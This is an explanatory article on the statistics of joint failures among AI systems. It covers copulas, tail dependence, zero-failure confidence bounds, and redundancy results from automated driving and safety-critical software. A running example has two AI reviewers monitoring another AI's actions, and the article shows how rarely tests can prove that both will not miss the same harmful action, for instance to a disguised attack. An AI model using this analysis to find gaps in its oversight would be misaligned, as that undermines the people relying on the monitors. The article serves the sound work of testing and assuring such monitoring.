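# Estimating how often AI systems fail badly together when joint failures are rarely seen

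## What is tail dependence, and what does it mean for AI systems?

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme values of two or more random quantities to occur together. Insurers use the idea to judge whether several very large claims will arrive at once, and investors to judge whether several shares will crash on the same day. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) wherever people rely on more than one system. A company may run two AI models as checks on each other. Across an economy, thousands of firms may each deploy their own system. In both settings the worst losses come from joint failures, events in which two or more systems fail on the same input or in the same period. Severe joint failures are so rare that a test seldom contains even one, which makes their frequency hard to estimate.

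Buying from several AI providers does not rule out joint failures. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on the reason: systems that look separate often run on the same infrastructure, use the same data and reach decisions in similar ways. Shared infrastructure is an example of a common cause, a single condition that makes several systems fail at once. The simplest way to assess a group of systems is to estimate each system's failure probability and add up the results, but common causes make this method unreliable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) rejects the method for AI and includes copulas, functions that describe how variables move together, among the alternatives.

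### Two reviewers

Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, watch the actions of another AI system and try to stop the harmful ones. Each reviewer misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. A tester gives both the same 10,000 harmful actions. Each misses about ten, and no action gets past both. How often will a harmful action get past both in real use?

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is each reviewer's marginal failure rate, meaning how often it fails regardless of what the other does. If r is the share of harmful actions that both reviewers miss, then A alone misses 0.001 − r, B alone misses 0.001 − r, and both catch the remaining 0.998 + r. These four shares are the joint distribution of the two reviewers' results. In a table of the shares, the marginal rates are row and column totals, which are written in the margins. These totals don't determine r, which can be anywhere from zero to 0.001, since no share can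 be negative.

That range is a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For any two events with probabilities a and b, the probability that both occur is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most the smaller of a and b. At the bottom of the reviewers' range, their misses never coincide. At the top, A and B miss exactly the same actions, so the company gains nothing by running B. Independence gives one value within the range, 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. A company that assumes independence could therefore understate the joint rate by a factor of up to a thousand, even if it knows each reviewer's miss rate exactly.

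The same uncertainty is easier to understand through the conditional failure rate q, the probability that B fails given that A has failed. Here q equals r divided by 0.001, which is 0.001 if the failures are independent and 1 if the misses coincide entirely. The only evidence about q from the test is A's ten or so misses, which is a very small sample. All these rates also depend on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions that the systems meet in real use.

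Joint failure rates in real AI systems can be close to the upper bound. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents built on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. They failed together on 36.3%, just under the maximum possible 37.2%. This makes independence a poor default, but it does not give a value of q for rare failures, because these failures were hundreds of times more frequent than the reviewers' misses.

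### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

To study dependence on its own, statisticians separate it from the marginal rates. Suppose that each reviewer produces a risk score, a continuous measure of how close it comes to failure on an input. For a reviewer this could be its confidence that a harmful action is harmless, and it misses the action when the score exceeds a set level. A's scores and B's scores may run on quite different scales. The remedy is to replace each score by its rank, the proportion of inputs on which that reviewer scores no higher. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any continuous score, so they carry no trace of the original scale. The joint distribution of the two ranks is the copula, from the Latin for a link:

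C(u, v) = the probability that A's rank is at most u and B's rank is at most v.

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this separation always works. If F and G are the marginal distribution functions of two variables (the probabilities that each stays at or below a given value) and H is their joint distribution function, then some copula C satisfies

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

When the variables are continuous, the copula is unique. Conversely, any copula combined with any pair of marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution, so an analyst can change the pattern of dependence between the two reviewers while holding each one's behaviour fixed.

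Independent variables have the copula C(u, v) = uv, and variables that always rise and fall together have C(u, v) = min(u, v). Every copula lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v), which are called the lower and upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If each reviewer misses a share p of harmful actions, the joint miss rate is 2p − 1 + C(1 − p, 1 − p). This equals p² when C(u, v) = uv and p when C(u, v) = min(u, v), the two values from the example.

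Testing each system alone, however thoroughly, reveals nothing about C. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) demonstrates this with synthetic data from two distributions that have identical marginals but different copulas. Their joint extremes differ substantially, and checking one variable at a time cannot detect the difference.

### The tail dependence coefficient

Choose a high rank u and ask how likely B is to exceed it when A has done so. This conditional exceedance probability depends only on the copula:

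q(u) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u).

At u = 0.999, q(u) is the q of the running example. The tail dependence coefficient, λ, is the limit of q(u) as u rises towards 1. It is 0 for independent variables and 1 for identical ones. The lower tail has an analogous coefficient, the limit of C(u, u)/u as u falls to 0.

The definition uses ranks because raw values can give contradictory results when two variables are on different scales. In *Estimation of the Tail Dependence Coefficient*, Sohkanen (2021) takes an exponentially distributed X and sets Y = 10X, so that the two are the same variable in different units. If both are compared to the same raw threshold, the probability that Y exceeds it given that X does is always 1, but the probability that X exceeds it given that Y does shrinks to 0 as the threshold rises. With ranks, λ is 1 in either direction.

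Variables with λ = 0 are asymptotically independent, meaning their joint extremes become ever rarer relative to single ones. The most familiar example is the Gaussian copula, the dependence pattern of the normal distribution. *Asymptotic Independence in Higher Dimensions and Its Implications on Risk Management* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2024) recounts that Masaaki Sibuya showed a pair of normal variables is asymptotically independent for any correlation ρ below 1. Sohkanen's proof shows why. If A's score equals a large value t, B's score is normally distributed around ρt with a spread that does not depend on t. To reach t as well, B must exceed its expected value by (1 − ρ)t. Because this gap grows with t while the spread stays fixed, the probability that B reaches t falls to zero.

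The Student t copula behaves differently. One can build it by dividing two correlated normal variables by the same random quantity. Whenever this shared divisor happens to be small, both variables become large at once, much as a common cause would make them. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, governs how often that happens. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the coefficient, which is the same in both tails:

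λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the distribution function of the ordinary Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is about 1.29, T gives about 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0 and the same ν, λ is about 0.08. As ν grows, the shared divisor varies less and the copula approaches the Gaussian, a limit noted in *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* (2026).

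Two other standard families have tail dependence at one end only. The Gumbel copula has it in the upper tail. On the diagonal, C(u, u) = u^(2^(1/θ)), where θ is the copula's parameter, and taking the limit gives λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ). The Clayton copula has it in the lower tail, with λ = 2^(−1/θ). Quantargo's reference table lists both formulas. An analyst who uses a Clayton copula for failures has to define the score so that low values mean danger. If high values mean danger, λ for joint failures is 0.

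The choice of family matters a lot for the two reviewers. In the table below, every copula except independence has the same Kendall's tau, one third. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, equal to the probability that both reviewers rank two random inputs in the same order minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders. Each reviewer still misses 1 harmful action in 1,000.

| Copula | Parameters | λ in the failure tail | q at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 | Expected joint misses in 10,000 cases |
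|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | none | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian | ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| Student t | ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel | θ = 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| Clayton, low scores mean danger | θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, makes a similar comparison for two reinsurers, each with a 3% chance of default. With Kendall's tau at 0.25, both default 0.4% of the time under the Gaussian copula and 1.0% of the time under three copulas with λ of about 0.3. If the defaults were independent, both would default 0.09% of the time.

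Failures can be asymptotically independent and still occur together much more often than independent failures would. In the Gaussian row of the table, λ is zero, yet the joint miss rate is 54 times the independent one. With ρ = 0.5, q falls to zero slowly. It is about 0.13 when each reviewer fails 1 time in 100, 0.054 at 1 in 1,000, and still about 0.004 at 1 in a million, where independence would make it 0.000001. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* states formally that λ = 0 does not mean that the joint distribution splits into a product of separate ones for large values. For a system that operates at a fixed failure rate, q at that rate matters more than its limit.

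Checking pairs is not enough for groups of three or more. Das and Fasen-Hartmann distinguish pairwise asymptotic independence, in which every pair has λ = 0, from mutual asymptotic independence. The mutual version requires that, in every subgroup, the probability that all members are extreme becomes negligible relative to the probability that all but one are. It implies the pairwise version, but the reverse does not hold, even for Gaussian copulas. For example, if reviewers A and B have independent normal scores and a third reviewer's score is in effect their sum, rescaled to the same spread, then each pair is asymptotically independent. But when A and B both have extreme scores, the third almost certainly does too, so the company can't rely on it to catch what the other two miss.

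### Yes-or-no failures and graded severity

λ is defined for continuous variables, but testers usually record AI failures as yes or no, such as whether an answer was wrong or whether a reviewer stopped an action. This changes what they can learn from the data.

For two yes-or-no variables, Sklar's theorem still supplies a copula, but it is no longer unique. Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, show that a copula fits a two-by-two table if it has the right value at a single point, which for the reviewers is (0.999, 0.999). Suppose a tester knew that the joint miss rate was exactly 1 in a million, the same as under independence. By Genest and Neslehova's formulas, the copulas that fit would have values of Kendall's tau from almost −1 to almost +1. Any λ from 0 to 1 would also fit, as it would for any joint rate above zero. This is because λ depends on how the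 scores behave above the level at which both reviewers fail, and a record of misses contains no information about that region.

Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, concludes that analysts should stop looking for a whole copula in such data. A two-by-two table of probabilities has three free numbers. The marginal rates fix two of them, and the third describes all the dependence. Geenens favours the odds ratio as this third number because rescaling the rows and columns leaves it unchanged. It is the product of the "both fail" and "neither fails" shares divided by the product of the two "only one fails" shares. If the reviewers' q were 0.1, their odds ratio would be about 123, against 1 under independence. Given the marginal rates, q and the odds ratio determine each other, but q has a more direct meaning for someone deciding whether to pay for a second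 reviewer.

Some researchers keep the copula by assuming a hidden continuous variable behind each yes-or-no result and counting a failure whenever that variable crosses a threshold. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, fits a Gaussian copula to language models' errors in this way, and *CopRoute* (2026) uses both Gaussian and Student t versions to generate artificial failures. With many systems, the patterns of shared failure can at least show that a copula fits badly, but with only two, almost any copula family has a parameter value that reproduces the two-by-two table of results. The λ from such a fit is therefore a property of the family the analyst chose.

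Estimating λ itself therefore requires a graded measure. One option is a risk score recorded for every input, including inputs that the system handles correctly. The score helps only if inputs with higher scores are closer to failure. A reviewer that is confident about ordinary, harmless-looking actions may miss a disguised attack for a reason the score doesn't measure. The other option is the size of the loss, which suits insurers because claims are measured in money. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* covers a report by the AI insurance company AIUC with a scenario in which one severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario has no probability attached, but it illustrates a scale on which losses can be more or less extreme. Without a score or a loss size, one can only estimate q and, for larger groups, the all-fail rate,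 which is the probability that every system in the group fails on the same input.

### Redundant checks and separate deployments

Redundant checks let a harmful action through only if every reviewer misses it, so the all-fail rate matters most. With two reviewers, that rate is the marginal failure rate multiplied by q. Chen applies the same reasoning to schemes that select one answer from several language models. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no vote or selection rule can be right on more than 95%.

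Whether a high q is good or bad depends on how the systems are combined. Positive dependence raises the risk for redundant systems, but Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that it lowers the risk for a chain of AI decisions in which a single error at any stage spoils the result. One such chain classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack. If an error by either reviewer spoiled the result, the probability of failure would be 0.002 − r, which falls from nearly 0.002 under independence to 0.001 when their errors always coincide.

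For separate deployments, the quantity to estimate is the probability of a very large total loss. Suppose that 1,000 firms each run an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious failure in a given month. The expected number of failures is one a month, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same month is about 1 in 10 million. If the systems always fail together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The loss could be disastrous even if most systems kept working, since a hundred failures might already exhaust the insurers' funds. The conditional failure rate gives a first indication of this risk, because once one firm's system has failed, the expected number of other failures is 999 times the average q. That is about one under independence and about 260 if q is 0.26. Where the losses vary in size, λ between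 firms' losses measures how far the largest ones tend to coincide.

Insurers also make this distinction. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

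## Why do ordinary tests reveal so little about joint failures?

In the test of 10,000 harmful actions, reviewers A and B never missed the same one. Two independent reviewers would almost always produce that result, but reviewers that fail together far more often would frequently produce it too. The statistical upper limit on the joint miss rate after a test of this size is too loose to distinguish nearly independent reviewers from reviewers that share a quarter of their misses.

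### The rule of three

Suppose that the true joint miss rate is r and that the test cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution. The chance of no joint miss in n cases is then (1 − r)^n, which shrinks as r grows. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

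For the two reviewers, n is 10,000, so the upper bound on the joint failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate expected under independence. Only A's ten or so misses help to bound q, the chance that B misses an action that A has missed. B caught all ten, so the upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. (The shortcut 3/n gives 0.30 here because it is accurate only for samples above about 30.) B may therefore miss about a quarter of the actions that get past A, whereas an independent B would miss one in a thousand.

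Larger tests tighten the bounds slowly. The table shows how many harmful actions the reviewers would have to check without a joint miss.

| Upper bound on the joint miss rate | Corresponding q | Harmful actions needed | Chance that independent reviewers produce no joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 300,000 | 74% |
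| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 3,000,000 | 5% |

Even ideal reviewers, whose misses are independent, would usually fail the test in the last row, because three million actions would produce three joint misses on average.

Because joint failures are rare, a test that finds none also provides only weak evidence. With the Gaussian copula of the earlier table, joint misses are 54 times as frequent as under independence, yet 58% of tests with 10,000 actions would still contain none. A test with no joint misses is only 1.7 times as likely under independence as under that copula. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same kind of calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. If a model produces no harmful output in the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. A model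 that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would pass that test 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts, about a fifth of the size of the reviewers' test.

In Kaur's analysis, clean results can still be informative. If the true harm rate is 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. More modest claims require fewer tests. By the same formula, *CORE-RL* (2026) needs only about 45 failure-free runs to certify, with 90% confidence, that a control policy learned by trial and error fails at most 5% of the time. Such tests are often large enough to estimate marginal failure rates, but joint failure rates can be hundreds of times lower, and the number of cases needed rises in proportion.

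### Clopper–Pearson intervals

The rule of three applies only when a test contains no failures, but a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 works for any number. For k failures in n cases, it gives a 95% confidence interval. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. When there are no failures and the whole 5% is assigned to the upper limit, the method reduces to the formula above.

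A's ten misses in 10,000 actions give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000, so the tester knows A's marginal failure rate to within about a factor of two. If B had also missed one of those ten, the interval for q would run from 0.003 to 0.45. That one joint miss would prove that joint misses happen but leave their frequency uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, breaks down when a test records no failures. The calculated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width and suggests certainty, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out. Clopper–Pearson intervals, by contrast, are often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval, which stays sensible near zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally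 likely. For no failures in ten cases, the upper limit is about 0.21 with Wilson, 0.24 with the Bayesian interval and 0.26 with Clopper–Pearson. The choice of formula barely matters when the sample is this small, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) argues that a prior based on real knowledge could matter a lot.

Groups of more than two systems need even more data, because the tester has to bound many joint rates at once. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs. To have 95% confidence in all 45 bounds together, a tester can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises each bound from 3/n to 6.8/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, in which many outcomes are possible and none of them appear in the sample.

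### Redundant perception in automated cars

The joint failure rate is hard to measure directly, so engineers would like to infer it from each system's individual failure rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines whether this works for the neural networks that an automated car uses to detect other road users.

Testing a whole automated driving system directly would require a vast number of labelled images. Road traffic in Germany killed 3,046 people in 2019, roughly one for every 250 million kilometres driven. Under the most favourable assumptions considered, an automated car should be ten times safer, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate is then one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 15 billion kilometres without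 such a failure. One labelled image every ten metres would mean 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

Now suppose that two networks process the road images separately and the car misses a hazard only if both networks miss it. If the networks fail independently, each at rate p, the system fails at rate p². Engineers then only have to show that p is below about one failure in 71,000 kilometres, the square root of the tolerable rate. They can test each network alone, at a slightly stricter confidence level so that both conclusions hold together. This takes 52.2 million images in total, nearly 29,000 times fewer than the direct test.

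Slight dependence removes most of this saving. Gottschalk and colleagues measure dependence by the error correlation φ (they write it ρ), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no records of failure. For two systems with the same failure rate p and the joint failure rate r,

φ = (r − p²) / (p(1 − p)), and so r ≈ φp + p² when p is small.

Dividing by p gives q ≈ φ + p. For rare failures, φ and q are therefore almost the same number. If φ is 0.01, the term φp is far larger than p², and the system fails about a hundredth as often as one network. Each network's failure rate may then be only 100 times the tolerable system rate, where independence would allow 71,000 times. The data requirement can fall by a factor of 100 at most. Separate test sets for the two networks and the stricter confidence level use up part of even that, as the figures from Gottschalk and colleagues show:

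| Test design | Images, favourable assumptions | Images, unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the whole system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent networks | 52.2 million | 98.9 billion |
| Two networks, φ = 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three independent networks | 1.54 million | 1.95 billion |
| Three networks, φ = 0.01 | 5.04 billion | 94.3 trillion |

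For the two AI reviewers, an error correlation of 0.01 would raise the joint miss rate from 1 to 11 in a million.

Proving that φ is small enough to test the networks separately takes about as many cases as a direct test of the whole system. To keep most of the saving from separate tests, φ has to be about as small as p, which is the square root of the tolerable system rate t. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate of φ from N cases has a standard error of about 1/√N. The upper limit on φ is then z/√N, where z depends on the confidence level. This limit has to be below √t, so N must be at least z²/t, and z² lies between about 3 and 14 for the confidence levels considered.

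The normal approximation behind this formula is doubtful for such rare events, but simple counting gives the same answer. Two independent networks fail together about once in every 1/p² cases, and p² is the tolerable system rate. To check whether joint failures are more common than that, engineers must observe both networks for as long as a direct test would take. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore allows redundancy to reduce the test requirements for automated driving only if engineers verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their model.

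Gottschalk and colleagues also measured φ between pairs of small image classifiers. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from separate halves of the data. On small colour photographs, the corresponding values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Varying the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training pushed φ below 0.3 on the letters, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had correlations of about 0.25 without this penalty.

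These early results come from simple networks that were wrong on roughly 10% to 34% of the images, so they don't establish φ for rare failures in current systems. φ can be much higher when systems share a model. The two agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* failed together on 36.3% of missions and had an error correlation of 0.92. All these values are far above 0.01, which is already enough to limit the saving to a hundredfold.

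### Older results on ultra-reliable software

Software engineers ran into the same limits in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted computers on passenger aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated how long it would take to observe a single failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

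The usual remedy was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider a system of three versions that fails when at least two are wrong at once. Each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical faults in hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but they find no comparable reason to accept it for design errors, which come from human reasoning.

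In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of containing no joint failure. If it contained none, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate of about 34,000 times the rate expected under independence.

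It is much easier to refute independence between failures by experiment than to establish it. For ultra-reliable systems, Butler and Finelli write, "negative results are possible, but never positive results." John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together often enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that AI judges missed 5.2% of dangerous actions together, where independence predicted 1.1%. In each case, the joint failures were frequent enough to count.

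Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that one reason two versions of a program fail together is that some inputs are harder than others. If version A fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so version B is more likely to fail on it too. This is true even if the teams that wrote them never communicate and make no common mistake in their reasoning.

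They also ask what a failure-free record says about the future. For an observer who begins with no information about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without strong prior evidence of reliability, a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. If at least one reviewer caught each of 10,000 harmful actions, it is as likely as not that at least one of the next 10,000 will get past all of them. Strong prior evidence would improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that developers usually have any. If a regulator wants a median time to failure of a million hours and the developer can test for only a thousand, almost all the confidence that the system meets the target has to come from evidence available before the test.

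Cheaper computing has relaxed part of this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that simulation makes much longer tests practical, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the equipment that runs and scores them is reliable. They also argue that no single numerical limit applies to every system. Running three million automated cases on a pair of AI reviewers may well be feasible. But if 1 in 10,000 of the actions labelled harmful is actually harmless, both reviewers would rightly let it through and the tester would record a joint miss. These labelling errors alone would produce 100 times as many apparent joint misses as independent reviewers would.

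### Obstacles that more tests do not remove

The calculations so far assume that the systems stay the same, the test cases resemble real use, and each case adds new information. All three assumptions are often false in AI deployments.

Replacing models limits how much evidence can accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even after a single software fault is repaired, only a long failure-free run can show that the repair introduced nothing worse. Replacing an AI model changes far more than one fault. Changing either system in a pair also ends their joint record, so a pair lasts less time than either member. If the company replaces each reviewer twice a year, at different times, a given pair lasts three months on average. At 100,000 harmful actions a month, three months of data can put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the joint miss rate, but only if no joint miss occurs.

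A good record with earlier versions helps only a little. If ten successive versions all met a reliability target, and an observer began with no opinion about the developer's success rate, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next version an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. The company may also not know when a version has changed. During Yang's tests, a model other than the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge. In 36 of those batches, the substitution showed only in a field stored with each call.

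Failure rates also change with test conditions. A rule-based filter in Yang's study missed 13.4% of dangerous actions across all the test collections, but 52.9% in the one that came from outside the project. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate under another unless some further assumption links the two. The prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, and real attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks.

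A small gap in a test's coverage can account for more joint failures than all the cases the test includes. If a new disguise deceived both reviewers every time and appeared in 1 of every 10,000 harmful actions in real use, it alone would make the joint miss rate 100 times the rate expected if the reviewers failed independently. Testing more cases from the old collection would never reveal it.

Test cases are also often not independent, because testers generate many prompts from one template and a model tends to handle all the variants alike. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of variants per template and c is the correlation between results within a template. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants and c = 0.1, a test carries only 29% of the information that its size suggests. If all 25 variants succeed or fail together, the reviewers'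 10,000 actions amount to 400 independent cases, and the bound on the joint miss rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Consecutive frames of driving video are also nearly identical, so Gottschalk and colleagues counted only one image every one to ten metres.

The loss of information is greatest for common causes that come and go over time, such as an outage at a shared provider. Running ten thousand actions in one afternoon samples the provider's condition roughly once. After a year of daily checks without a joint outage, the upper bound is still about three a year. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, three years of records contain 36,000 firm-months but only 36 months in which the whole group could have failed. If it never did, the upper bound on that event is about 8% a month, however many firms are in the record. That is 80 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed in the example.

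Incident reports from real use offer more data, but they are selective. When A misses a harmful action and B stops it, no harm follows and probably nobody files a report. The recorded incidents would then mostly be ones that both reviewers missed, and an estimate of q based on them would be close to 1 whatever its true value. Among separate deployments, an outage that stops hundreds of firms on one day attracts more attention than hundreds of scattered failures. Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction, because companies have commercial reasons to keep serious failures private. Littlewood and Strigini list such incentives among the obstacles to learning from experience.

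Published test results are also incomplete. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm measure with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of cases. None of the nine reported how strongly results within a test depended on one another. To estimate q, an outsider would also need to know which cases each system failed, to match one system's failures with the other's.

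## Can the joint tail be worked out from ordinary correlation?

A tester can work out the joint tail for two systems from their correlation and failure rates, but not for three or more, even with exact values for every failure rate and pairwise correlation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the joint failure rate r in terms of the error correlation φ when the two systems' own failure rates, a and b, may differ:

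r = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Correlation is of little use for estimating joint failures without each model's own failure rate. Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read AI models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairs of models from different families had a lower average correlation (φ) than pairs from the same family (0.35 against 0.42). But in different-family pairs, both models accepted the same false claim slightly more often, 8.9% of the time against 8.4%.

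### Three systems with the same pair statistics

Suppose three systems A, B and C each fail on 1% of inputs and every pair is independent, so any two fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If all three were fully independent, they would all fail together on 1 input in a million. But the pairwise failure rates are consistent with all three failing together at any rate from zero to 1 in 10,000.

Three systems, A, B and C, have eight possible patterns of failure. In four of them an odd number of systems fail (one or three), and in the other four an even number do (none or two). Adding a small probability δ to each odd pattern and subtracting δ from each even one raises the all-fail rate by δ without changing any failure rate or pairwise correlation. For example, the event "A and B both fail" consists of one odd pattern, in which all three fail, and one even pattern, in which only A and B fail.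 The first gains δ and the second loses δ, so the event's probability stays the same. The same cancellation happens for every other combination of results from any two systems.

The process can continue until some pattern's probability reaches zero. Subtracting δ from the odd patterns, instead of adding it, lowers the all-fail rate. The table shows both limits in cases per million inputs.

| Systems that fail | Full independence | Lowest all-fail rate | Highest all-fail rate |
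|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| A and B only (likewise for each other pair) | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| A only (likewise for B and C) | 9,801 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| None | 970,299 | 970,300 | 970,200 |

At the lowest rate, C always works when A and B both fail, and at the highest rate it never does. So a company that already has A and B can't tell from pair statistics whether C would be a perfect backup or a useless one.

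Chen proves the general result in the same way, using three models that are each wrong half the time and that all fail together either never or a quarter of the time. The mathematics is much older. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit the mathematician Sergei Bernstein with an early example of three variables that are independent in pairs but not as a group. Fontana and Semeraro (2017), in *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins*, show that a joint distribution with given failure rates and correlations can be found by solving a set of linear equations. For three or more systems, these equations usually have many solutions.

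*Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2025) describes every possible joint distribution of failures for three systems with the same failure rate p. If p is at most one third, each of these distributions is a mixture of six extreme ones. All three systems can fail together in only one of the six, and in that one, whenever one system fails, the other two do as well. The all-fail rate is therefore p multiplied by the weight of that distribution in the mixture. In the example, the weight can be anything from 0 to 1%. At 1%, the systems behave identically on one input in a hundred, and no two of them fail together on the rest.

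The uncertainty grows with the number of systems. Specifying how often each combination of failures occurs among n systems takes 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers. For 67 systems that is about 10²⁰, and the failure rates and pairwise correlations supply only 2,278 of them. Pairwise data do set a firm upper limit, because all the systems can't fail together more often than any two of them do, but this limit may be very loose. Ten systems that each fail 1% of the time and are pairwise independent could still all fail together on 1 input in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ if they were fully independent.

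### Tetrachoric correlation

To get a single answer from pair data, an analyst has to assume something about larger groups. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, applied to hidden scores that each produce a failure when they fall below a threshold. The correlation between two hidden scores is the tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900. It is the value of ρ that satisfies

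Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(a), Φ⁻¹(b); ρ) = r.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts each failure rate into a threshold, and Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their thresholds. The equation makes the model reproduce each pair's observed joint failure rate.

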